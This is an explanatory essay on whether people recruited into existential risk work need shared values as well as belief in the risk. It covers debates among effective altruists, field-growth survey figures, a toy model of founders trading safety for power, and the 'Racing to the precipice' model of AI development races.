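# Recruiting people into existential risk work: whether they must share values as well as beliefs about the risk, and what happens when the convinced seek power

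## What does it mean to agree about the facts of existential risk but not about values?

Existential risk work aims to lower the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Its two main concerns are artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pandemics. The work includes technical research, law and policy, and field-building, which means bringing people, money and institutions into the field. Field-builders disagree about what a recruit has to accept. Some would recruit on belief in the danger alone. Others want recruits to share certain values too, because they fear that people who see the danger but want other things will accept more risk in exchange for power. They usually cite the founders of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI as examples.

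Two people, Ida and Tom, might apply to an AI safety organisation, each believing there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. Ida's main goal is to prevent that, while Tom's is to be the one who builds the AI. They have empirical agreement, which here means sharing a belief about a fact, in this case the size of the danger. It is much less clear whether they have moral agreement, which means sharing values, or how much of it a recruiter should ask for.

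### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. COVID-19 was a worldwide disaster but came nowhere near ending humanity. Clatterbuck's talk *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) describes existential risk as the "curtailment of the potential moral value in the future", through extinction or a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover.

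Whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on values. Suppose people live in comfort forever while machines make every decision that matters. Someone who prizes self-government would call this an existential catastrophe, but someone who counts only wellbeing might not. Two people who both say "10% existential risk" may therefore have different events in mind. It is safer to compare their estimates of the chance that everyone dies.

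Much existential risk work has drawn its people from effective altruism, the movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A stronger version holds that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how their actions affect the very distant future. The EA Survey, a regular poll of the movement, asks people whether they agree with this stronger version, according to a comment under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

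Two further terms come from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about how many people there should be. On the total view, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains in total, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On both views, extinction is bad because about eight billion people would die, but the total view adds the loss of all the good lives that would have followed, which a person-affecting view largely leaves out.

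### Facts and values in the case for working on AI risk

People often argue in one line that AI could cause extinction, so people should work on preventing it. That conclusion requires at least one premise about values, in addition to facts about what AI could do. In full, the argument needs at least six premises, and a person could reject any one of them while accepting most of the others.

| Premise | Kind | Someone who would reject it |
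|---|---|---|
| There is a real chance, say 10%, that AI kills everyone within a few decades | Empirical | An engineer who expects AI to stay easy to control |
| Work done now can lower that chance | Empirical | A pessimist who thinks nothing will help |
| The job on offer would lower it | Empirical | An applicant who thinks safety research mostly speeds AI up |
| Everyone dying would be worse than almost any other harm a person could work on | Moral | Someone who thinks animals would gain more from human extinction than people would lose |
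| A modest cut in the chance of a vast harm deserves great effort, even if the effort probably proves needless | Moral | Someone who prefers to do a smaller good with near certainty |
| The recruit should give other people's survival real weight against personal pay, fame and position | Moral | Someone who will do the work for as long as it pays |

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, the AI safety researcher Nanda bases the case for working on existential risk on either of two empirical claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or that a biological agent has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. He estimates the AI risk at 10–20%, with high uncertainty. He calls the claims weird and thinks newcomers are right to be sceptical of them, but he thinks the case needs very little moral philosophy once someone accepts either one.

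The person-affecting view already gives a strong reason to act, because a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million. Counting the billions who might live later makes that reason stronger. Nanda, who works full time on AI safety, is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest sum of wellbeing. He leans vaguely towards person-affecting views, puts people alive now well above those in the distant future, and does not really consider himself a longtermist. He sees basically no important consequence of these disagreements for what he does. His example shows that someone can work on existential risk without sharing longtermist values, though he is only one person, and one who enjoys the company of effective altruists.

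Population ethics still matters when the risk is very small or when some people would survive. If the true chance were one in a million, the expected toll among the living would be about 8,000, and the case for devoting a whole career to the risk would have to rest on future generations. Nanda grants something close to this when he writes that the longtermist claims may matter much more to people who reject his probabilities. He also notes that it is easier to argue that a disaster would kill nearly everyone than that it would kill literally everyone. That difference matters a great deal to a longtermist, because survivors could rebuild, but it matters less to Nanda because the collapse of civilisation seems to him bad enough to spend a life trying to prevent.

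Nanda also says people can reasonably disagree with the premise on small chances, that it is worth spending heavily to prevent a disaster that may never come, though most people already expect bridges and aeroplanes to have failure rates far below 0.1%. He pays less attention to the premise about oneself. He remarks that he finds it easier to draw motivation from intellectual satisfaction and social proof than from the risk itself, and that being around effective altruists makes the work feel high-status. This remark is about day-to-day motivation, and many people in worthy jobs could say the same, but it suggests why the premise about oneself is hard to observe. As long as the work that lowers the risk is also interesting and admired, people who hold that premise will behave in much the same way as people who don't, and the difference will show only when working on safety requires them to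 give something up.

Tom may accept every premise Ida does except the one about weighing other people's survival against his own position. Or he may accept that one too and disagree with her about a fact, because he thinks someone will build the AI anyway and that his own version would be less dangerous than a rival's. His ambition would then follow from a belief that evidence could in principle change, and it would be a mistake to call him selfish. He would say much the same things at an interview in either case, and he may not be sure himself which motive is his.

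### Four things that people call shared values

People who say that allies in this field should share values can mean at least four separate things: which outcomes are good, how much other people's interests matter relative to one's own, which methods a person refuses to use, and who may legitimately hold power.

The dispute between the total and person-affecting views concerns outcomes, as do the questions of whether animals count and whether a rich world under tight control is better than a poorer and freer one. Introductory material on effective altruism often dwells on such questions, which Nanda complains about. But agreement about outcomes guarantees little else about people's values. A manager at an AI company might think, exactly as Ida does, that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Yet when a safety test comes back with a bad result a week before a launch that will make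 him rich, he approves the launch. He ranks the outcomes as she does, but he has let his own fortune outweigh a small added danger to everyone else.

People differ in how much weight they give others' interests relative to their own, and few are wholly impartial or wholly selfish. Even a wholly selfish person has some reason to fear extinction, because he would die in it, but that reason is only as strong as his wish to save his own life. Someone who cares about others may still be unscrupulous. A donor may give away half her income and then, for the sake of others, lie to a journalist about a rival laboratory because she expects the story to slow its work.

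Her lie is a matter of means. Most moral codes forbid some acts even in a good cause, such as lying, breaking promises and seizing control by force or fraud. People in existential risk work can disagree about how firm these rules are. Some would keep a promise even when breaking it seems likely to lower the risk, while others treat promise-keeping as a habit that a large enough danger overrides. A person can also be strict about means and still hold alarming views about government. An engineer might always tell the truth and honour every contract, yet believe that the few hundred people who understand AI should decide its future for everyone, without a vote.

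The remaining question is who may hold power, which is easy to confuse with what means are acceptable. Suppose a company is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and that it competed fairly and told no lies. Its honest conduct does not settle whether its directors may then use the system to set the terms on which everyone else lives. Someone can also have sound views on power but not on outcomes. A civil servant may insist that only a government answerable to voters should control such a system, yet think a disaster is bad only to the extent that it harms her own country. She could approve a gamble with the lives of people in other countries that Ida would refuse.

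Separating the four limits what each side of the recruiting dispute can claim. Nanda argues persuasively that a recruit need not settle population ethics before working on AI risk, but the argument is about outcomes, so a recruiter may still have reason to ask about honesty or power. Belief in longtermism is also a poor test of character, because Tom could be a devoted longtermist. Power-seeking, meaning a person's or organisation's effort to gain control over technology, money, institutions or policy, can go with any motive, including a wish for a vast and happy future.

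### How people come into the field

How people enter the field affects which of these beliefs and values they have been asked to accept. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism, credits much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, of whom 300 did technical research. One reader objected that the count missed dozens of organisations, so the real numbers may be higher.

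The older routes into existential risk work were effective altruism groups, many of them at universities, and rationalist forums. The best known forum is LessWrong, a website about clear reasoning where many people read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in 2026, has the most recent survey figures. Its author, Asya, works at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who did such work or seemed fairly likely to. Respondents named the four influences that had mattered most to their careers, without a list to choose from.

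| Influence | Share who named it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences (EA Global and EAGx) | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| The philosopher William MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| The philosopher Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| LessWrong | 4% | 12 |

In all, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The team ran the survey partly to judge its own grants, and it looked for people whose work it thought valuable, so the figures probably make the routes it funds look better than they are. The figures also provide little evidence of what respondents believed when they arrived.

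In the career stories that Asya gathered, moral philosophy is a large part of Catherine's route into AI safety but does not appear in the summary of Adam's. Catherine found 80,000 Hours before university, read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and came round to AI safety by arguing with friends there. Adam already thought that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be frightening if anyone built it. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety, made most of his close friends in it, and went on to a research post.

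Even people who come to existential risk work through effective altruism do not all share the same values. In the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, respondents gave AI risks and global poverty and health the highest priority, ahead of biosecurity and animal welfare. People with quite different ideas of a good outcome might choose those top two causes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists were lukewarm about making longtermist causes the movement's main focus.

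Fellowships have since become a major way into the field. MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London, offers mentors, funding, housing and talks. By its own figures, it has trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security. More than 200 are at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which build the most advanced AI systems as well as study their dangers. Only six people in Asya's 2023 survey named MATS among their top influences, but the survey probably came near the start of the field's expansion. If the *Field Growth Analysis* is about right, nearly two thirds of the jobs that existed in 2025 had appeared since 2022.

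Ordinary hiring is harder to measure. Several of Asya's subjects got their current jobs by applying, after a student group or fellowship had drawn them into the field, and 80,000 Hours runs a job board that lists openings across it. Someone who answers an advertisement for a security engineer may never have met an effective altruist. The employer will learn whether that person can do the job, and perhaps how likely they think extinction is, but few job interviews cover who should be allowed to control an AGI.

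## Is belief in the risk enough to recruit on?

Nanda published an argument for leaving moral philosophy out of recruitment in February 2022, soon after he joined Anthropic, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. He was writing for people who design introductory courses and give career advice in effective altruism. He thought most of them were longtermists who wanted more people to work on AI and pandemics, but that they often taught newcomers moral philosophy first. He preferred to start with the danger, and he sketched how he would explain it to someone clever who was new to the ideas.

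### Nanda's pitch

The sketch opens with people who did enormous good, such as Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat Nanda credits with probably saving over 250 million lives. Nanda concludes from such cases that it is worth acting on an important idea that few others believe, and that most of the things that changed the world were new technologies. He thinks AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, stand well above other technologies still in their infancy.

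Nanda's argument about AI risk starts with the human brain. Evolution had to limit the brain's energy use and fit the head through a birth canal, so engineers may well be able to do better, and nothing obvious stops them at the human level. People could then end up like gorillas, which survive mainly because a cleverer species wants them to. Engineers also find it hard to specify exactly what a machine should aim at, and a machine that plans well might have reason to compete with people. Nanda claims only that the argument is strong enough to support his 1%, not that it is watertight.

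For biology, he asks the listener to imagine COVID-19 with smallpox's 30% death rate. Some laboratories have tried to breed bird flu that spreads between people, and some companies that make DNA to order would not stop a customer who tried to print smallpox. He finds it harder to see how a pathogen would kill everyone, and he has thought about biology less, so he puts the risk at only 0.1%.

The last step is the moral one, and he keeps it very short. Lowering these risks matters, he writes, "under most reasonable moral views".

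Each extra step in an argument can lose the listener, and Nanda thinks a recruiter can ask people to accept only a few strange ideas. In the discussion under his post, he argues that if a recruiter can present only one, it should be the claim about risk. Someone who accepts that claim will probably go along with most of what the movement recommends, whereas someone who cares about future people but thinks AI is harmless will reject most of it. Some people find the risk convincing but longtermism repellent, so he would rather not make them accept both.

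A commenter called Mau doubted that the budget is fixed, because caring about the distant future gives people a reason to look into the risks. Mau added that people who sign up for a course on effective altruism already like ethical reasoning, so philosophy may put off fewer of them than Nanda feared. By the end the two nearly agreed. Nanda was content for courses to include longtermism after the material on risk, as long as nobody came away thinking they had to accept it before working on AI.

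Another commenter pointed out that many people already say, when asked, that an existential catastrophe is likely, but it isn't clear that they really believe it. If they don't, a recruiter learns little from hearing a candidate agree.

### Longtermism as a slogan

Two months after Nanda, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar complaint about publicity in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*. Funds and a forthcoming book were presenting the work as longtermism, which he thought rarely added anything in practice and might do harm. His main example was AI. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. On that schedule the danger threatens people who are already alive, so a recruiter need not mention distant generations. In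 *#1* of their newsletter *Future Matters*, Van der Merwe and Stafforini took his worry to be that longtermism may be a worse brand, though not necessarily a worse philosophy.

MacAskill, whose book Alexander had in mind, replied under the post that in tests, the public had reacted similarly well to both messages. He also thought the agreement between longtermists and everyone else about what to do was fragile and could break down as more money came in.

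Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that funded the growth of the longtermist community, extended the argument from publicity to recruitment. She did so in a memo, *EA and Longtermism: not a crux for saving the world*, which she wrote in the summer of 2022 and published the following year. She asked her colleagues to imagine waking with no memory of how they had come to the work, and then being shown the evidence of imminent danger. She doubted they would decide that the best way to recruit others was through a philosophy of doing good or a theory about the far future. She thought they would tell people that they and their families might die because a small group was being reckless with technology.

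Zabel suspected that the existing approach was losing capable people who found it too philosophical, and that her colleagues overrated it because it had worked on them and brought them company they enjoyed. She also thought it slightly dishonest to invite people into a general search for ways to do good while expecting them to end up working on AI. She thought the approach was out of date, too. Ten years earlier, few people without an unusual moral outlook would have taken the danger seriously, but by 2022 the public had seen a pandemic and rapid progress in AI. When Tom Barnes suggested in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (2023) that fear of bad publicity explained the move away from longtermism, she replied that recruiters had mostly cared about catastrophic risk all along and were using an inherited vocabulary.

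Zabel wanted to shift a medium-sized share of the effort for a few years while keeping the older route open, and she took the evidence against this seriously. A surprisingly large fraction of the people doing valuable work had come through effective altruism, and in 2022 she knew of relatively few whom the risk alone had drawn in. Some colleagues told her that they particularly wanted people with "cosmopolitan, altruistic values" around such a powerful technology. Zabel granted that shared values would make a recruit more useful, other things being equal. For example, the welfare of digital minds might one day seem more important than keeping AI under control, and a recruit who cared only about extinction would then no longer share her priorities. She thought this was worth watching for but did not outweigh the case for recruiting more widely.

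### Whether any values will do

Effective altruists have also long made a more general argument that would make a recruit's values almost irrelevant. Suppose a woman thinks mathematics is the only thing that makes life worth living. If everyone dies there will be no more mathematics, so she has a reason to prevent extinction. Someone who lives for friendship or for the worship of God on earth has a reason to prevent it too.

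The philosopher Theron Pummer argued for this kind of convergence in *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have an obvious reason to prevent a catastrophe. Pummer thinks that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and virtue ethicists, who start from good character, also have strong reasons. Any plausible version of their theories, he argues, gives results some weight. He extends the argument even to egoists who accept that a good life involves more than their own pleasure. Here he draws on Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people value in their lives would lose its point if nobody came after them.

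The argument still does not apply to everyone. A man who believes he owes nearly everything to his own family may leave the world's survival to others, and someone who thinks life contains more suffering than happiness may not regret its end. A larger gap is that Pummer claims only that lowering existential risk is very important on every plausible view, and deliberately leaves open how it compares with other good causes. The mathematician has a reason to prevent extinction, but she may do more for mathematics by teaching it, unless extinction is fairly likely and her help would make some difference. Pummer also says that deontologists and virtue ethicists have very strong reasons to lower the risk at least when acting on them would not mean doing much harm to others or damaging their own character. People who agree on the goal can therefore differ over what they would do to reach it.

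A later post, *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, concludes that people should argue about particular problems and actions and spend less time on the theory. The one exception is work to improve the far future rather than ensure there is one, which probably does need longtermist values to motivate it.

### What a life saved would cost

A commenter under Nanda's post tested the pitch by estimating the cost per life saved. The commenter assumed that $100 billion would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and that extinction would cost 56 billion lives, counting seven generations of eight billion people, including everyone alive now. On those assumptions, the money would save 56 million lives on average, at about $1,780 each. The commenter compared this with about $4,500 per life saved by a charity that gives children preventive malaria drugs. The two figures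 are in the same range, and the figure for extinction is far less certain, so it isn't obvious that an altruist should give up on malaria.

The $1,780 also depends on counting future generations. On a strict person-affecting view, the same $100 billion saves eight million lives at $12,500 each, nearly three times the cost of saving a life with malaria drugs. Neither calculation uses Nanda's 1%. That figure limits how much risk could be removed, but the cost per life depends on how much risk a given amount of money would remove. Ben Millwood made much the same point to Nanda in the comments, saying that an important problem is not enough without a good plan for reducing it, and Nanda conceded it.

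The replies mostly disputed the $100 billion. Thomas Kwa's best estimate was that cutting the risk by 0.1 points would cost less than $10 billion. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thought the next $10 billion might well cut the risk by a whole point, though he expected later money to achieve far less, possibly much less than 0.1 points for each $10 billion. In a separate discussion, under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, one commenter supposed that cutting the risk by one point would take $26 billion, the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. These figures imply very different costs per life saved.

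| Assumed spending and cut in extinction risk | Cost per life, counting only people alive now | Cost per life, counting seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion for 0.1 points | $12,500 | about $1,780 |
| $10 billion for 0.1 points (Kwa's upper limit) | $1,250 | about $180 |
| $26 billion for 1 point | $325 | about $46 |
| $10 billion for 1 point (Todd, for the next $10 billion only) | $125 | about $18 |

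The commenter who gave the Manhattan Project figure was replying to a researcher whose more optimistic calculations put the cost of saving one living person at about $9,000, enough to save roughly two people from malaria. The researcher accepted that all such calculations are partly guesswork, because there is little evidence of how much any project lowers the risk.

For people who count only the living, then, whether Nanda's conclusion follows depends on who is right in a hundredfold disagreement about what money can achieve. Linch, another commenter, thought that work on catastrophic risk probably beats global health even for them, but only by a factor of ten to a hundred, which new evidence could easily wipe out, whereas a longtermist has far more room for error. Linch also expected values to influence which work people choose within the field, and thought someone who cares mainly about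 the present should favour preventing disasters over preparing the survivors to rebuild. People may divide in a similar way over whether to pause AI development.

Nanda's own reply matters more for recruitment, because a recruit offers labour rather than money. He argued that the field finds it very hard to turn billions of dollars into useful work, so a person able to do AI safety research should do it rather than take a well-paid job in order to donate. The field has nearly tripled since he wrote, and the shortage of such people may have eased. Still, someone with the right skills could reasonably choose AI safety even if malaria drugs were the better use of donations.

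### What a recruiter gives up by leaving values out

In November 2023, after several organisations had renamed their teams and funds to refer to catastrophic risk instead of longtermism, Barnes granted that the change would probably bring in more people and money. But a message about catastrophes blurs the difference, vital to longtermists, between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. It also gives people no reason to care whether humanity, once safe, achieves 1% of what it could or all of it.

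Barnes also worried about how recruits would respond to new evidence. If the case for work on catastrophic risk turned out to depend on longtermism, and longtermism proved false, an impartial altruist should move to whatever helps people and animals most today. But a recruit who had never got into the habit of comparing causes would keep working on catastrophic risk. He also thought it was bad practice to give people one reason to take a job while wanting them to take it for another.

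Vanessa, who works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist, objected that his talk of publicity made people like her sound like an audience when they are already doing the work. Even people with narrow loyalties could join the coalition, because something that would kill nearly everyone would kill most of whatever group they care about. Another commenter, Arepo, turned the charge of dishonesty around. He argued that recruiters who take seriously only disasters from which humanity could never recover are misleading people when they warn them that they and everyone they know might die.

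Most of what Barnes fears losing concerns outcomes, and recruiters could make up for some of the loss with a reading list after people join. Arden Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) makes a broader case. Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, wrote it as a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers and published it as her personal view on 25 September 2025. She believes AI may soon pose moral questions nobody has faced, such as whether to grant AI systems rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to be first to AGI. She grants that people can often behave well without thinking about morality, because experience has taught them good habits. But she argues that those habits and rules of thumb may fail in a radically changed world, and that people will then have to work out what is right and do it because it is right.

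Her other reason is that AI is full of temptations from money, hype and politics. She thinks a moral community helps its members resist them by rewarding people for doing the right thing instead of the cool or profitable one. She considers effective altruism imperfect at this but better placed than the professional AI safety field, which in her view avoids large moral questions to look normal.

Koehler's argument about new questions applies much more to some jobs than to others. Belief in the danger is enough for a biologist to do a good job of checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, because the aim is already settled. Someone advising a government on the legal status of AI systems has to decide what to aim for. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wants the movement to take on more work of that kind, such as work on the welfare of AI systems, and says that Koehler's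 memo has similar themes. If the field moves that way, its members will face more decisions that they can't settle by agreeing about extinction.

Organisers who read the memo before publication left anonymous notes on it. One agreed that people don't currently need effective altruism to see why AI safety matters, but thought this would hold only for a very short time, until hard choices arose about what kind of future to create. Another observed that it can get harder to tell how altruistic people are from their work on AI alone. A third note was less encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach values. Its writer thought that explaining the movement's concepts achieved little, and that the material worked mostly by attracting people who were already that way inclined and putting them in touch with each other.

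Public critics doubted that the community resists temptation at all. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, called the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" and said that young members were afraid of not seeming elite. Ben West replied that in his experience effective altruists filled over 80% of the places on the least glamorous safety projects, and usually under a quarter of those on the teams that police misuse at the leading AI companies. Both relied on personal experience. But Elmore's complaint points to a weakness in Koehler's argument. A community rewards whatever its members admire, so if they admire jobs at the leading companies, belonging to it will make those jobs more tempting.

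The commenters also disagreed about how much the values of safety researchers matter. calebp said that almost all the people he considered the best contributors to making AI go well held values typical of effective altruism, whether or not they used the name. David T replied that this was unsurprising if he meant people in a few small institutes, since the movement steers its members into them. According to titotal, the people building the models are the ones who matter, and the good values of safety researchers achieve nothing unless the researchers have a real say in how companies build AI. On that view, recruiting only people with the right values could leave the movement with little influence over how AI is built. Recruiting ambitious people who merely believe in the danger might bring more influence, but a commenter under Nanda's post had already warned that such people may trade safety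 for power.

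## How could someone who believes in the risk come to trade safety for power?

The commenter under Nanda's post thought recruiters might want moral agreement because people who accept the facts but have different values "may be more interested in trading x-risk points" (percentage points of existential risk) for power. The commenter didn't think this reason was overriding and didn't know of any such case in biology, but found it a fairly compelling account of how DeepMind and OpenAI began.

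According to the comment, the founders accepted several but not all premises of the argument about AGI. That leaves open which premises they rejected, and the objection applies only if they rejected a moral one.

### When joining a race pays

Suppose Tom, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10%, is deciding whether to start a company that will race others to AGI. The sum that follows is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Starting the company raises the risk of catastrophe by d, because the extra competition makes everyone hurry. It also gives Tom a chance q that humanity survives with him in control of the technology. Humanity's survival is worth V to him, and being in control is worth an extra B. On average he loses dV by joining and gains qB, so joining pays if

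qB > dV, which is the same as B/V > d/q.

If d is 2 percentage points and q is 25, d/q is 0.08, so Tom should start the company if he values control more than 8% as much as survival.

The 10% risk does not appear in the condition because Tom faces it whether or not he joins. A recruiter who learns that he believes in it therefore learns little about what he will do. The overall risk matters only through q, because Tom has to survive to be in control. If the risk without him were 50% and his chance of winning stayed the same, q would fall to about 14% and the threshold would rise to about 15%. Great pessimism would therefore raise the threshold, but it wouldn't necessarily stop him from joining.

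Tom could build the machine despite having a family, because he thinks they already face a 10% chance of death and he would be adding two percentage points to it. People sometimes reply that nobody with a family would build a machine he expected to kill them, which may be true of someone who thinks his own company would make extinction nearly certain.

His values determine V and B. If he cares only about his own life, control has to be worth 8% of that life to him. If he counts eight billion other people equally with himself, his enjoyment of control has to outweigh 640 million lives, which it could hardly do. Even if he valued each stranger at a millionth of himself, control would have to be worth about 640 of his own lives. Few people's concern for strangers grows in proportion to the number of strangers, but the calculation suggests that a recruit doesn't have to be unusually altruistic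 to turn down this trade, as long as he wants control only for his own enjoyment.

### Three founders who make the same choice

Ruth agrees with Tom about d and q but does not want power for its own sake. She sincerely believes that the future would go better for everyone with her in charge, because she would share the wealth and keep the technology away from tyrants. If she expects it to go more than 8% better, she starts a company too. Caring more about other people does not restrain her, because her B grows in proportion to V. For example, if she is a longtermist who counts trillions of future lives in V, she also counts 8% of them in B.

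Karim thinks the race will happen anyway and that a careful company would make it safer, so he puts d at minus 2 points. He would start the company even if control were worth nothing to him.

| Founder | Effect of joining on the risk, in the founder's view | What control is for | Where the founder differs from Ida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Raises it by 2 points | His own satisfaction | How much other people count |
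| Ruth | Raises it by 2 points | A better future for everyone | Who may hold power, and whether Ruth would use it well |
| Karim | Lowers it by 2 points | Nothing beyond lowering the risk | What joining does to the risk |

Only Tom fits the objection as the commenter put it. Ruth also trades safety for power, but she does it for other people's sake, and whether altruists behave this way is an empirical question. Karim doesn't think he is giving up any safety.

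Investors, journalists and recruits would have trouble telling the three founders apart, because all three raise money, hire quickly and try to stay ahead. They also all have a reason to talk like Karim in public, since his account is the most likely to attract staff who care about safety. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first two chairs, saying that its founders wanted AI to be widespread and thought that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. A founder can say something like that sincerely, but since Tom could say it too, it wouldn't help outsiders tell the founders apart.

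Waiting to see what happens would not settle the matter either. Humanity has an 88% chance of surviving if Tom is right about d, and a 92% chance if Karim is right. An observer who initially thought each equally likely to be right, and then saw humanity survive, should be only about 51% confident in Karim's estimate. The observer would learn more if a more careful company pulled ahead, because Karim should then be content to close his own company and help the rival, while Tom would want to carry on. But Karim might honestly doubt that the rival was more careful, and such choices may not come up until a founder already has the money and staff to ignore advice.

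Tom may need to deceive only himself. Nobody can measure d. Suppose a fair-minded person could put it anywhere from minus 3 to plus 5 points. Tom would like to be in charge, so he spends more time on the arguments for a low figure: his rivals won't stop, they are less careful than he is, and nobody listens to a critic who has built nothing. Karim relies on the same arguments, and some of them may be sound. Tom's estimate drifts from plus 2 to minus 2, and he comes to believe what Karim does.

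Working at the company may then reinforce Tom's belief. People who think the company makes the world more dangerous are less likely to join and more likely to leave, so he hears fewer doubts each year. Tom differs from Karim in that his belief depends on his wanting it to be true, which neither he nor an interviewer could easily check.

### Racing to the precipice

The values of d and q in Tom's sum were invented. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much danger a race creates when every team responds to the others. They wrote it as a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published a version in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

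In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins; s is subtracted because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

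A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it se, and the cut gains it εse/μ on average. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε, for an average loss of ε/n. The gain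 and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on Δ, the strongest team's lead over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ from winning, compared with s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, so it holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e.

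| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Risk of disaster at low μ | Risk of disaster at higher μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

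With two teams, μ = 1, enmity of 1 and no information, each team sets s at 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity makes it worthwhile for both to take full precautions, and the risk falls to zero. Applying the other formulas at μ = 1 gives these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 0 | 0% | 33% | Almost 0% |
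| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk whatever the teams know. More teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, at μ = 6 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

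Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows its own skill or its rivals'. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on the enmity between the teams and on how much skill matters.

A team's values enter the model through enmity, e. In Tom's sum, survival under a rival is worth 1 − e and control adds e, so his threshold of 8% corresponds to an enmity of only about 0.07. A team may have high enmity because its leader wants to win, as Tom does, or thinks a rival would rule badly, as Ruth does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. That partly supports the commenter, since teams with shared aims would race less hard.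 But two companies full of longtermists could still have high enmity if each thought the other would misuse the technology.

Low enmity does not always make a race safe, either. The formula for private information still gives a 33% risk of disaster when two teams hardly care which of them wins. Each team expects a weaker rival to be less careful. If it took more care, it might lose to that rival, so it is just careless enough to stay ahead. Karim could defend each team's choice, even though the two choices together create the risk.

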